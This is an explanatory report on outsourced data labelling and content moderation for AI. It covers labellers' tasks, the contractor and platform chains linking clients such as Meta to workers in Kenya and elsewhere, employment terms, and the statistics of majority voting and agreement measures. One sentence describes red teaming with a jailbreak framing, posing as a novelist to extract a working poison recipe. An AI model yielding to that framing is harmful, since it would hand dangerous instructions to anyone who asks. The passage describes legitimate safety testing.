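# Outsourced data labelling and content moderation for AI, and the gap in labour protection between countries

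## What data workers do for AI systems

Data workers label, check, rate or moderate data so that an AI system or online platform can function. For example, they outline each pedestrian in a street video so that a self-driving car can learn from it, pick the better of two chatbot replies, or watch a violent clip that a social network's users have reported. The clients, the companies that order and use this work, are mostly large technology and AI firms, and they seldom employ the workers themselves. They buy the work from outsourcing contractors, which hire people who usually work in an office, or through labour platforms, which are websites and apps that distribute tasks to people they usually treat as self-employed. Much of the work goes to countries with low wages and many educated people out of work. CBS News named Kenya, India, the Philippines and Venezuela among them.

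These workers usually have less protection than they would if the client employed them to do the same work in its home country. People disagree about whether anyone planned this labour-protection gap. Joan Kinyua, a former labeller who leads Kenya's Data Labelers Association, argues in *Human Capital* (2026), an interview published by the AI Now Institute, that the hardships of the job are "intentionally designed that way". Others describe data work more favourably, as a way into the digital economy that brings foreign currency and extra income to people with few alternatives. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for Germany's development agency, GIZ, mentions this view but questions whether it holds without regulation.

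### From raw data to a public chatbot

The makers of a chatbot that handles text and images start by collecting raw material, much of it from the web. Data workers gather text, audio, images and video and clean up what they find. Sometimes they have to produce the material themselves. One client offered Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller, £10 for a dozen photos or videos of children smiling and playing, according to Arets in *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*.

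Workers then label, or annotate, the data by attaching to each example the answer that the model is meant to learn. In a typical image task, the worker draws a rectangle, or "bounding box", round every face in a photograph and labels it. In another task, the worker describes what happens in a video. Both examples come from a 404 Media article that Black Agenda Report republished. With text, a worker might mark a customer's message as a complaint or a question. The material can be grim. For a model to learn to write autopsy reports, people have to sort and annotate thousands of crime-scene images, as AFP reported in Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). Small groups of researchers and AI practitioners write the labelling scheme and the instructions, and annotators apply them, as Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reimagining Data Work*.

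Labelling of this kind made modern image recognition possible. A Stanford project that began in 2007 distributed 3.2 million images to about 49,000 workers in 167 countries (Rani, Gobel and Dhir, 2024). Language models, however, get most of their general ability from predicting the next word in enormous quantities of unlabelled text. Data workers contribute afterwards, when developers train the model to act as an assistant.

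Some data workers write example answers. A worker receives a request, such as explaining to a tenant how to get a deposit back, and writes the reply a good assistant would give. Developers then train a model to imitate thousands of these replies.

Ranking is quicker. The worker reads one request and two replies and picks the better reply. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any reply a score. They adjust the scores until 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)), where r_A and r_B are the scores of replies A and B, matches as closely as possible the chance that a person prefers A to B. Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88 per cent. The developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A choice that takes a worker a few seconds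 therefore helps to grade a vast number of replies that nobody reads.

In red teaming, workers try to provoke harmful output from a model before its release, for instance by posing as a novelist who needs a working recipe for poison, and record what succeeded. Developers also need examples of harmful content to train their filters. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes the best-known case, in which workers in Kenya read and tagged violent, hateful and sexually abusive passages to train a detector to recognise such text and keep it out of ChatGPT.

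Content moderation continues for as long as the product is in use. A moderator opens a reported post or a model-generated picture, compares it with the client's rules, and leaves it, tags it or removes it. Software now does part of this work, but Tubaro (2025) explains in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* that people train the moderation algorithms, check their performance and step in where they fall short. Tubaro also describes "impersonation", in which people accompany or replace an algorithm that cannot handle the task. Michael Geoffrey Asia did similar work in Kenya. Koebler (2026) reported in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Asia spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame and then started a second job as the human behind AI "sex bots", switching personas on an algorithm's instructions.

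The stages repeat because models are used in new situations and their performance drifts. The same person may work on several stages. Of 134 Kenyan data workers surveyed in December 2025 for *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), 120 labelled data, 67 moderated content, 52 cleaned data and 33 checked user preferences. In another survey, for *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), 78 of 81 respondents called themselves content moderators, and 18 of those also labelled data. A law or company policy that applies only to "moderators" or only to "annotators" would therefore cover some of these people for only part of their working week.

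### Employees, platform workers and WhatsApp recruits

Workers can do the same labelling task, such as drawing bounding boxes, under very different terms, and Kanyugi has worked under two sets of them. He got an economics degree in 2016, could not find a job in finance, and passed a test at CloudFactory, a contractor that specialises in AI data. There he worked four-hour shifts in the office, labelling images and maps. Such contractors have supervisors, team leaders and attendance rules, and their workers have contracts, though often short ones (some cover only a few days, CBS News reported). Kanyugi worked in the office as a freelancer. Freelancers were paid only for the hours they worked, without the insurance, pension and maternity leave that regular staff received.

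In 2020, one worker opened an account on Remotasks, a labour platform of the American company Scale AI. Workers on such platforms create a profile, accept the terms and conditions, and take tasks from home as they appear. They are usually paid by the task, and the platform regards them as independent contractors. Several companies can be involved in running the work. Microsoft runs a platform called UHRS, but workers enter it through vendors such as Clickworker and Appen, which manage registration, payment and support (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, *Data Work in Egypt*, 2025). The model is also spreading to people who signed up for other kinds of platform work. GIZ describes a pilot that Uber began in September 2025, in which ride-hailing drivers in 12 Indian cities can also do data labelling.

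Informal workers have no contract and often do not know whose data they are labelling. The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya* reports on an investigation by the magazine Rest of World into Chinese AI companies that need people to label huge volumes of video. Organisers recruit Kenyans, often students, in WhatsApp groups and pay them through M-Pesa, a mobile payment service.

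Whether a job is informal in this sense depends on what the worker can point to once hired, not on whether they heard about it from a friend or a middleman. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* reported that intermediaries look for recruits in Nairobi's slums and present the work as a prestigious tech job. Asia belonged to a circle of six friends who called themselves "the Brotherhood", each of whom had to bring three job openings a week. A contractor's employee can at least point to a named employer, and a platform worker to an account and its terms, but someone recruited over WhatsApp may have only a phone number.

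### Who they are

Most data workers are between 20 and 35, and a large share have been to university, according to GIZ. It maps the main centres in South Asia (India, Pakistan and Bangladesh), Southeast Asia (the Philippines, Indonesia, Vietnam and Malaysia), Africa (Kenya, Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa) and Latin America (Venezuela and Argentina). Language partly explains these locations. Workers in the Philippines moderate content for American platforms, and French companies send work to French-speaking Africa, as the sociologist Antonio Casilli told Arets.

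In 2024, Raymond and colleagues posted a questionnaire for platform workers in Egypt as a task on Microworkers and Clickworker, and received 639 complete responses. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 76 per cent were men, 74 per cent were between 18 and 34, and about 70 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree. Although they spent only about 12 hours a week on platforms, three in four said they depended on the work to pay their bills, and 83 per cent gave financial necessity as their main motive. In a focus group, one participant wondered whether to hide an engineering degree, because some workers believe that hiding their qualifications improves their chances of getting tasks.

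Kenyan respondents appear similar in age and schooling but work quite different hours. In the December 2025 survey, 77 were men and 57 women, most were between 20 and 40, and about half worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Most had at least four years' experience, which fits Kinyua's complaint that companies treat the work as entry-level even though people have done it for a decade. A smaller survey, WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), had 57 respondents. Their average age was about 27, and most had bachelor's degrees.

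None of these studies used a random sample. The Egyptian study reached only people who were on a platform at the time, so it doesn't cover workers in contractors' offices. Both Kenyan surveys went out through workers' own organisations, whose members may have more grievances than their colleagues. These sampling differences probably explain some of the contrast in hours. Despite the different methods, the typical respondent across the studies is young, educated and short of other work.

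Data workers in rich countries can also have bad jobs. A report from the American union CWA describes low wages and traumatising conditions among those in the United States.

### Why nobody knows how many there are

The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023) estimates that there are between 154 million and 435 million online gig workers, or 4.4 to 12.5 per cent of the world's labour force. This is the most widely circulated figure, but it includes gig workers of every kind, such as designers, programmers and translators, so it can't serve as a count of data workers.

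The range is wide partly because the two estimates used different methods. The researchers reached the lower figure by scraping websites and using traffic data to estimate unique registered workers, leaving out China. They reached the upper one by surveying internet users in 17 countries and scaling up the answers. The survey method also counts "marginal" gig workers, defined by the World Bank as people who spend less than ten hours a week on gig work and get less than a quarter of their income from it. Anyone counting data workers faces the same choices. Appen has a registered "crowd" of more than a million people in about 170 countries, according to Rani and colleagues. But some of them may have done a single task years ago, and some may also be registered with several other companies.

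National figures have similar problems. An often-repeated estimate of 1.9 million Kenyans covers all digital labour and includes about 1.2 million gig workers. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* counts nearly 200,000 "flexible earning opportunities" and 9,000 employees in the United States in 2024. These opportunities are not equivalent to jobs, and Scale AI, which commissioned the study, has an interest in a high count.

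Estimates of the number of data workers are skewed as much by definitions as by methods. Raymond and colleagues count liking posts and subscribing to channels as data work because, they argue, such clicks train recommendation algorithms. Many other researchers would leave them out. Estimates of the market's value also conflict. Oxford Economics values the American market alone at $2.7 billion to $5.0 billion in 2024, while a market-research estimate that Tubaro cites puts the whole market at $3.77 billion in the same year. It seems safe to say that millions of people have done data work at some time, but nobody has established how many live on it.

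### What had changed by late 2026

As models improve, each extra simple label from a non-specialist improves them less, and clients want people who can find what the models still get wrong. A doctor might write a diagnostic case that the model gets wrong and a marking scheme for its next attempts. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes who does this better-paid work: professionals coping with layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a second job in the evening, and people with new advanced degrees who can't find a job. Demand has grown fast. Handshake AI, which began in June 2025 and can draw on more than 500,000 users with doctorates, now takes in nearly $1 billion a year from AI training, up from $550 million in January 2026, according to AI for Social Impact's newsletter *Deep Dive*.

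Models have also taken over some of the labelling. A model can propose bounding boxes for a person to correct, or rank replies against written rules, and developers can generate artificial examples, called synthetic data, instead of collecting real ones. GIZ points out that people still have to validate and refine synthetic data, which can repeat old biases or miss context. Online hiring shows some sign of the change. UNDP's *Lessons from Online Gig Work in India and Indonesia* (2025) reports that automation-prone online jobs declined faster after ChatGPT appeared, although demand for clerical work, including labelling, had risen in 2020 and 2021. Those figures come from an index of online platforms, so they leave out work done in contractors' offices and through WhatsApp groups.

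Much low-paid labelling work remains. *An AI job boom?* (Yang, 2026) still found a growing workforce in August doing tedious, temporary work on text, images, audio and video. Some of this work comes from new products. In early 2026, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that Kenyans at the contractor Sama were annotating uncensored footage from Meta's camera glasses. In April, Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi after Meta ended a major contract (WeeTracker, *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub*, 2026). The loss of that one client is enough to explain the layoffs, so they are not proof of automation.

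The growth in specialist work offers little to the people who did the earlier work. Kanyugi found that tasks on Remotasks became more complicated while the pay fell. Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data in Kenya for eight years, told WageIndicator that employers outside the industry do not value that experience. He also said he did not know whether he would still have a job in a month or two.

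## From the AI company to the worker: the chain of contracts

An AI company that needs data work usually buys it as a service, through a contract with another company rather than with the people who do the labelling. In the simplest version, that other company is an outsourcing contractor whose subsidiary in the workers' country is their legal employer. Longer chains can also include platforms, recruiters and team leaders.

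Meta, for example, hired Sama, a San Francisco company formally named Samasource Impact Sourcing Inc. (TechCabal, *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*), to label recordings from its camera glasses. The labelling took place in Nairobi at Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited, according to HapaKenya (2026). (EPZ stands for export processing zone, a status that gives exporters tax breaks.) Workers there had to view, categorise and describe whatever the cameras had recorded, and this was one of several contracts between Sama and Meta, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*.

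Sama tried without success to negotiate after Meta gave notice in 2026, according to the journalist Caleb Sama (2026), in *Sama to Lay Off 1,100 Workers in Kenya After Meta Contract Ends*. The contractor then had to notify the authorities and the 1,108 employees it was laying off under section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act, which covers redundancies. Meta made the decision that ended most of these jobs, but it had no one to make redundant because it did not formally employ anyone in that office.

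### Why clients buy the work instead of hiring

Companies have practical reasons for using contractors. The need for labels rises and falls with each new model. A social network needs moderators in dozens of languages at all hours, and a contractor already has the offices, recruiters and supervisors. These reasons are good for a three-month labelling project but weaker for content moderation in a major language, which a social network always needs.

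Critics put more weight on cost and responsibility. Tubaro argues that outsourcing lets AI producers benefit from data workers' labour without managing them, supervising them or setting their wages. Adio Dinika of the Distributed AI Research Institute makes a similar point in a Rest of World article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* (2025), saying that intermediaries take the blame when bad labour practices come to light. The practical reasons and the critics' reasons can both apply to the same contract.

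### What the client and contractor agree

Contracts between clients and contractors are rarely public. In outsourcing generally, the two companies first sign a master agreement on liability, confidentiality, data security and notice. For each project they add a statement of work with the volume, deadline, required accuracy and price. The price may be per hour or per accepted item, and only part of it reaches the worker. The client also writes the labelling rules and often provides the labelling software. Its security terms can even cover whether workers may have a phone at their desks.

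These terms become orders for individual workers even if the client never speaks to them. If a client wants 100,000 passages reviewed in 20 working days and the contractor has 100 people for the job, each person has to review 50 a day. If the client also checks a sample and rejects any batch with more than 5 per cent errors, the contractor will want to catch the errors first and will probably hold its workers to a stricter limit than the one it agreed to.

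Mophat Okinyi, a co-author of *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, had to enforce such targets at Sama. He started there as a data labeller and became a quality analyst, a job that required him to put direct pressure on his team to complete 50 tasks a day. He worked nine hours a day, with an hour of breaks in total. Sonia Kgomo, who moderated Facebook content at Sama, also worked nine hours a day, but each of her breaks lasted no more than five minutes.

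This does not clearly amount to control by the client. A car maker also tells its suppliers how precise a part must be, and that does not make it the employer of their machinists. The comparison is less convincing for data work because the client is buying the worker's judgement. A rule about which videos count as violent describes the product but also instructs the person watching. Still, the contractor is more than a nominal employer, because its supervisors decide who works nights and who gets a break.

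In 2022 a former moderator sued Meta and Sama, arguing that Meta directly set the working conditions, according to *Kenya*, an analysis by SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinationals. Meta answered that it was not registered in Kenya and that Kenyan law did not apply to it. This argument concerns jurisdiction and doesn't settle who controlled the work. Kenya's courts have since rejected it.

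Kauna Malgwi, another former Facebook moderator at Sama, asked both Sama and Meta for her personal data. She was surprised when Meta sent some, because Sama had not told her that it shared her data with its client. Meta therefore held records on a worker it did not employ. This is only weak evidence that Meta supervised her, since anyone who logs in to a client's software needs an account.

*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* cites research finding that clients can improve conditions at a contractor if they insist, and Meta has said that it requires "industry-leading conditions" from its partners. But such a requirement is a contract term between two companies, and as a rule only those companies can enforce it. Anthropic also puts its welfare standards for crowd workers into its contracts with platforms, according to ConductAtlas, a site whose analyses a language model writes. ConductAtlas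 found neither the content of the standards nor any audit arrangements in the document it analysed, so outsiders can't tell how much the standards protect workers.

### The subsidiary and the worker's contract

The local subsidiary has the duties of an employer, such as paying wages, deducting tax, granting leave and keeping the workplace safe. It is legally separate from its parent, so workers who win a claim against it cannot automatically collect from the parent, let alone from the client. Campaigners therefore sometimes take their complaints to the parent. In September 2026 the French union CGT and two Kenyan organisations sent a formal notice to Teleperformance, the world's largest call-centre company. They accused its Kenyan subsidiary of failing to respect employees' fundamental rights, according to a Radio France Internationale report republished as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

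Two former employees, one from Sama and one from Teleperformance, obtained their contracts by requesting their personal data under European law. The terms appear in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*:

| | Sama | Teleperformance |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One year, renewed twice | One year, subject to business needs and performance |
| Probation | Three months | Six months, with 15 days' notice on either side |
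| Hours | 45 a week, on whichever shift the company assigns | 45 to 48 a week over five days, plus extra hours if business requires |
| Gross monthly pay | 60,000 shillings (about $464), a third of it an allowance | 30,000 shillings (about $232), plus a bonus of up to 20 per cent |
| Place of work | In or outside Kenya, as the company reasonably requires | Wherever management designates |

The two companies' pay figures are not fairly comparable, because the Sama employee was a Nigerian whom the company had moved to Kenya. Sama offered the flight, a month's lodging and a relocation allowance equal to a month's pay. It also promised an annual ticket home after the first year, which the worker says never came.

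No client is a party to either contract, but a client's plans can still affect the worker through them. If the client orders less work, the contractor can let a one-year contract lapse. The Sama employee's last renewal came one week before the job ended. Malgwi and Kgomo lost their jobs when the Facebook project moved from Sama to Majorel, a rival now owned by Teleperformance.

A moderator whom AlgorithmWatch calls Lawrence said that bonuses, schedules and contract renewals depended closely on computer-generated performance scores, so a slight drop could threaten both pay and job. Under the Teleperformance contract, good scores could add at most 6,000 shillings a month to a worker's pay.

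Two contracts are weak evidence about a whole industry, but the survey in the same study is consistent with them. Among the moderators who answered the question, the most common contract length was six to twelve months. Of the 55 respondents who gave their renewal history, 20 had been renewed at least three times. Some of them had in effect worked a long-term job on a series of short contracts.

### When a platform is the last link

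The chain may be just as long for self-employed workers, but no company in it accepts an employer's duties. Mindrift, a platform that recruits people to train language models, belongs to Toloka, which is part of the Dutch company Nebius Group. Reporters whose project appears on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website collected thousands of Mindrift's job advertisements and concluded that the company hires far more people than it has work for, because a large pool of workers helps it win contracts from big technology companies. A platform that pays by the task can keep thousands of people waiting for work at almost no cost, whereas an employer would normally owe them wages for that time.

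These workers' terms can be very open-ended. Under the labelling vendor Claru's standard contract, the *Annotator Master Services Agreement*, the annotator is the "Provider" and agrees to supply the equipment and do any task reasonably required to complete a project, even if the description omits it. Deadlines are "of the essence", which generally means that the other side may end the contract over a late delivery. The annotator therefore has the obligations of a small business, but works on the vendor's platform and follows its formats and timetable.

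The difference from employment is clearest when the work stops. In March 2024, according to *DATA4MODS*, Remotasks abruptly closed in several countries without explanation, leaving workers in Kenya and Nigeria unable to work. Sama's employees at least received redundancy notices.

### A map of the African supply chain

The 2025 release *DATA4MODS* announced the first map of this industry in Africa. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss non-profit that works on data rights, made the map with the African Content Moderators Union, whose leaders wanted to know where potential members worked. The Data Empowerment Fund supported the project, according to the web page *Data4Mods*.

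The researchers started from what union members knew about their former employers, because contractors change their names and say little about their operations. They checked and added to this using company websites, noting each firm's headquarters, other offices, size and clients. They then drew the links with mapping software. The questionnaire and the two employment contracts provided separate evidence about working conditions.

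In *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce*, Wangari and Vaidyanathan reported for Rest of World on a map of outsourcing centres in Africa. The map's first version shows 78 centres across 39 of the continent's 54 countries, and Nigeria has the most, with eight. It also traces work from the 39 countries to contractors, mostly in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, and from there to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung. Hugo, for example, has its headquarters in Michigan, contracts with Meta and Google, and runs centres in South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya. Only four of the outsourcing firms were African. By December 2025 the researchers behind the map had raised the number of countries to 43 and listed 17 firms, six of them with African headquarters.

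This is good evidence that the industry reaches well beyond Nairobi and that most of the work is for clients abroad, but it doesn't reliably show the industry's scale. The researchers acknowledge that they relied on companies' marketing pages. One firm, Africashore, accounts for 36 of the 43 countries, so the total may rest largely on that firm's description of its own reach. Africashore's listed workforce of 3,047,956 also seems implausible, since it would make the firm a bigger employer than Walmart. The 410,000 employees listed for Teleperformance Nigeria are almost certainly the group's worldwide staff.

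The map also can't show how many people at a centre do data work, whose data they handle or what the client pays. The researchers found client information for only seven firms, and a bank listed as a client may have bought call-centre services rather than data work. A network with no office or website would not appear on the map.

### The WhatsApp chain to Chinese companies

*The Hidden Kenyan Workers Training China's AI Models* (Dosunmu and Waithira, 2025) describes a network of this kind. One worker, Ken, was up at 3 a.m. in Nairobi deciding whether video clips of waves and a yoga pose were in slow motion. According to The Decoder, WhatsApp group organisers recruit workers through Google Forms, and the workers deal only with middlemen.

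During a trial phase, applicants have to classify up to 20,000 clips a day with 90 per cent accuracy, and the organisers may dismiss the whole team if it misses the quota. The regular workload is 26,000 clips per person per day. Shifts last up to 12 hours and pay as little as 700 shillings, or about $5.42.

Even in a 12-hour shift without a break, a target of 26,000 clips leaves 1.7 seconds for each. Ken had watched each clip several times, which would be hard to do at that pace. The clips may be extremely short, or few people may reach the target. A worker who reached it at the lowest rate would earn about 21 cents per thousand clips. By comparison, the Teleperformance salary comes to roughly 1,400 shillings before tax for a day of nine hours or slightly more.

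Workers in this chain are tightly controlled, although nobody in it accepts an employer's duties. Organisers post performance rankings in the groups every day, and the threat of dismissing a whole team gives its members a reason to police each other's speed. Even if a court would treat these workers as employees, they would still have to find out whom to sue. Payal Arora, a professor at Utrecht University, told Rest of World that such supply chains make accountability nearly impossible.

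The Decoder contrasts this network with American companies, which typically use established contractors. The contrast holds for Sama and CloudFactory but not for Remotasks, which belonged to the American company Scale AI and whose workers were not employees either. The account of the Chinese chain comes from a single investigation based on interviews with workers, so it doesn't show how much of the labelling for Chinese AI is done this way.

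### What confidentiality hides

Secrecy is common in the formal chain too. In the African survey, 42 respondents named strict nondisclosure agreements as a problem and 52 feared reprisals for speaking up. Most respondents were former employees whom the union had reached through its own networks, so these numbers may not be typical. Current employees were hard to recruit because they were afraid. Some moderators and labellers are officially "customer service representatives", which makes it harder for them to prove later what work they did.

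People higher up the chain may not know much either. Casilli told Rest of World that he sometimes interviews people at big companies who don't know how many such workers they have. A hospital that buys a chatbot is even further from the workers. Its contract is with the developer, and to learn who labelled the data it would need answers from several companies that have promised each other confidentiality. Reporters who investigated Mindrift wrote on the website of GIJN, a network that supports investigative journalists, that they came to believe the opacity was "by design".

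Companies have legitimate reasons to keep the material workers see and the rules they apply confidential. Data workers see private messages, faces and medical records. Labelling instructions can reveal an unreleased product or a model's weak points, and people who know the moderation rules in detail can evade them. Moderators may also be safer if the people they ban can't find them. These reasons don't explain why a worker should be afraid to discuss hours or pay.

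In recordings from Meta's glasses, workers in Nairobi saw people undressing and using the toilet. Confidentiality protected these people from having the footage passed on, but it also left them little chance of learning that strangers were watching until workers spoke to journalists, who published the story in February 2026. On 31 March, Kenya's data protection commissioner confirmed an investigation. By mid-April Meta had ended the contract, and HapaKenya reported speculation that the scandal was the reason.

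## How the work is made interchangeable

When Meta moved Facebook moderation from Sama to Majorel, new people had to take over decisions from Sama's moderators. A client can switch contractors like this only if the work doesn't depend on particular workers. Data work rarely does, because clients and contractors turn a judgement into a task that many people can do after brief training, and then check the answers statistically.

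### From a judgement to a task

To spread content moderation over hundreds of workers, the client splits a decision into narrow questions with a fixed list of answers. A specialist deciding whether a social network should remove a video of a street fight might watch all of it, look up the slang in the caption and find out who the people are. Moderators instead answer questions such as whether the video shows an injury or whether the caption praises the attacker, and software can then combine their answers into a decision. Labelling for self-driving cars is split in a similar way: one worker draws boxes round vehicles, another marks the edges of the road, and someone else checks the boxes.

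Detailed instructions specify how to label cases on which sensible people would differ. For example, someone pushing a bicycle could be labelled a pedestrian or a cyclist. Either label may be acceptable, but all workers have to use the same one, because a model can't learn a rule that its examples contradict.

Training is short. *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) describes a ten-day course for applicants at Sama, five hours a day, covering digital literacy, work readiness and the basics of annotation. Moderators interviewed for *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) usually had two weeks of training, followed by a dialect test and a policy test that they described as easy. The examples they were given came mostly from Western countries, such as posts on American celebrities' pages.

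Even researchers who publish their methods rarely describe how they trained their annotators. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers described recruitment for 90.4 per cent of the tasks but training for only 18.7 per cent. Some researchers may have trained annotators without mentioning it, and commercial projects may differ from academic ones.

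### Several answers to the same question

People with two weeks' training make mistakes, so projects usually send the same item to several workers and take the majority answer. They rarely collect more than three to five labels per item, according to *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017), although *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) describes a dataset with up to eight.

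Suppose that each worker is right 80 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, and that one worker's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. A majority of three is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

For five workers, the chances of five, four and three right answers add up to 0.3277 + 0.4096 + 0.2048 = 0.9421. The same calculation for less accurate workers gives very different results:

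| Each worker's accuracy | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

The majority vote of five briefly trained workers who are each right 80 per cent of the time is more reliable than one specialist who is right 90 per cent of the time. Any of the five could be replaced by a newcomer with the same accuracy without changing the reliability of the result. The client therefore doesn't depend on any one person, but has to pay for extra labels. If workers are right only 40 per cent of the time, adding more of them makes the majority vote less accurate.

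A simple majority can also mislead when one answer is rare. Suppose only 5 per cent of posts break the rules, and each moderator misjudges a fifth of the posts that do and a fifth of those that don't. If exactly two of three moderators vote to remove a post, the chance that it breaks the rules is only 17 per cent, because harmless posts are so much more common. If all three vote to remove it, the chance is 77 per cent. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues prove in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) that, for equally reliable workers who make both kinds of mistake equally often, a simple majority is the best possible rule only when the rarer answer's share of cases is higher than the workers' error rate.

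### When the workers share a mistake

The calculation above assumes independent errors, but workers with the same training and instructions often make the same mistakes. According to *Odds Law* (2026), n voters are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones, where γ is the correlation between their votes. At a correlation of 0.1, five voters are worth about 3.6 independent ones, and a thousand are worth about ten.

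*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on the same legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3 per cent of the time, against 90.5 per cent for the best single model, because the models that got a question wrong mostly chose the same wrong answer. This matters for data work because language models now do some of the labelling. Models used as judges can share a preference for longer answers or be swayed by the order of the options (*JABER*, 2026), so using several of them on a panel may add little independent evidence.

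Annotators also miss the same objects. *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024) tested the labelling of remotely sensed images. Independent annotators who voted made fewer false detections than annotators who checked one another's work in sequence, but they were no better at finding objects hidden by shadow or low contrast, which whole groups missed.

The knowledge that content moderators lack is often of a language or dialect. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025), an Internet Society Foundation article on the Maghreb, reports that vendors in the Arab world may give Tunisian posts to Egyptian moderators and Egyptian posts to Tunisian ones. Moderators told its interviewers that most of their mistakes came from not understanding the language. If five moderators vote on a post and four don't recognise a Tunisian insult in it, they will outvote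 the one who does. Former Quechua moderators told Elswah and colleagues that their rules were in Spanish, and that posts containing some harmful Quechua terms stayed up because those terms had no Spanish equivalent.

*Think Outside the Data* (2025) reports from interviews that companies try to send posts to people who speak the right language, but the software that identifies languages often fails on those with little training data. *AfriHate* (2025), which presents hate-speech data in 15 African languages, reports that the usual crowdsourcing platforms had too few annotators. The project instead recruited and trained native speakers and appointed a native speaker to check quality in each language. These workers were much less interchangeable than the vote count suggests.

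Workers sometimes disagree about a label without any of them having made a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined posts that three crowdworkers had each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 48.7 per cent of the training posts. Where they split between "hate speech" and "offensive", more than half of the disagreeing pairs had highlighted largely the same words as their reason. This suggests that they had different thresholds for hate speech, though with three workers per post the researchers couldn't rule out carelessness. A majority vote hides the difference and gives the model a single answer to learn. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that in some of the AfriHate data, when four annotators split evenly, a rule gave priority to the "hate" label.

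### Measuring agreement

Project managers need to know whether their workers apply the instructions in the same way. The share of items on which two people agree is a poor guide, because they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both people had answered at random but kept their own proportions of each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

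Suppose two moderators review 100 posts. Both keep 85, both remove 5, and each removes 5 that the other keeps, so they agree on 90. Each keeps 90 per cent of posts, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement and is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each had removed half of the posts and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would be 0.8.

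To check their language model, Kunilovskaya and colleagues had academics and students in their field read 41 papers and record how each had handled annotation. The readers agreed on 79.2 per cent of the entries, but their score on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that also allows for chance agreement, was only 0.585. A low score may be due as much to vague instructions or unclear material as to careless workers. Workers can also agree on a wrong answer, as when two moderators misread the same slang in the same way.

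### Scoring each worker

A manager can find out who is making mistakes by mixing in items with known answers, often called gold questions. For *MultiProSE* (2025), an Arabic dataset on propaganda and emotion, researchers added 100 such texts to each round of work and discarded annotations that scored below 70 per cent. One of the researchers had supplied the known answers, so the score measured agreement with that person.

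*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends using a few tens to a hundred "gold" questions, which look like the rest of the work but have answers that are known for certain. Using more of them makes a worker less likely to score badly by chance. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time has about a 9 per cent chance of scoring below 70 per cent on 20 questions, but less than a 1 per cent chance on 100. Because the answers must be certain, gold questions show little about how well someone handles ambiguous cases.

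Managers can also compare workers with one another. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) found that several prolific workers were submitting labels without reading the text. It calculated how often each worker matched the majority of the other seven people on an item, and removed the labels of those who did so less than a quarter of the time. It later restricted the work to people who had done at least 20 items and matched the majority at least half the time. For *CMHG* (2025), a dataset in minority languages of China, annotators earned 0.25 yuan for a rating on the same side of the scale as the majority's and another 0.25 yuan if it was close to the average.

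Such checks catch people who click at random, but they don't distinguish carelessness from knowledge that the other workers lack. The moderator who recognises the Tunisian insult is outvoted and, under a scheme like this, also loses the payment.

### Good reasons to standardise, and the cost to workers' standing

Much of this would be useful even if no one wanted to control workers. Millions of items need labels, more than any one person can produce. Users of a social network can reasonably expect similar posts to get similar treatment. Written rules make mistakes easier to trace, and splitting the work can keep any one worker from seeing a person's whole file.

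The alternatives also need some standardisation. Gao and colleagues held workshops in which journalists and activists discussed how to label news about gender-related violence. The participants contributed knowledge that a fixed list of answers would have excluded, but the organisers still had to limit how much context to consider and work towards what they call a "tactical consensus". This process would be hard to repeat for millions of posts.

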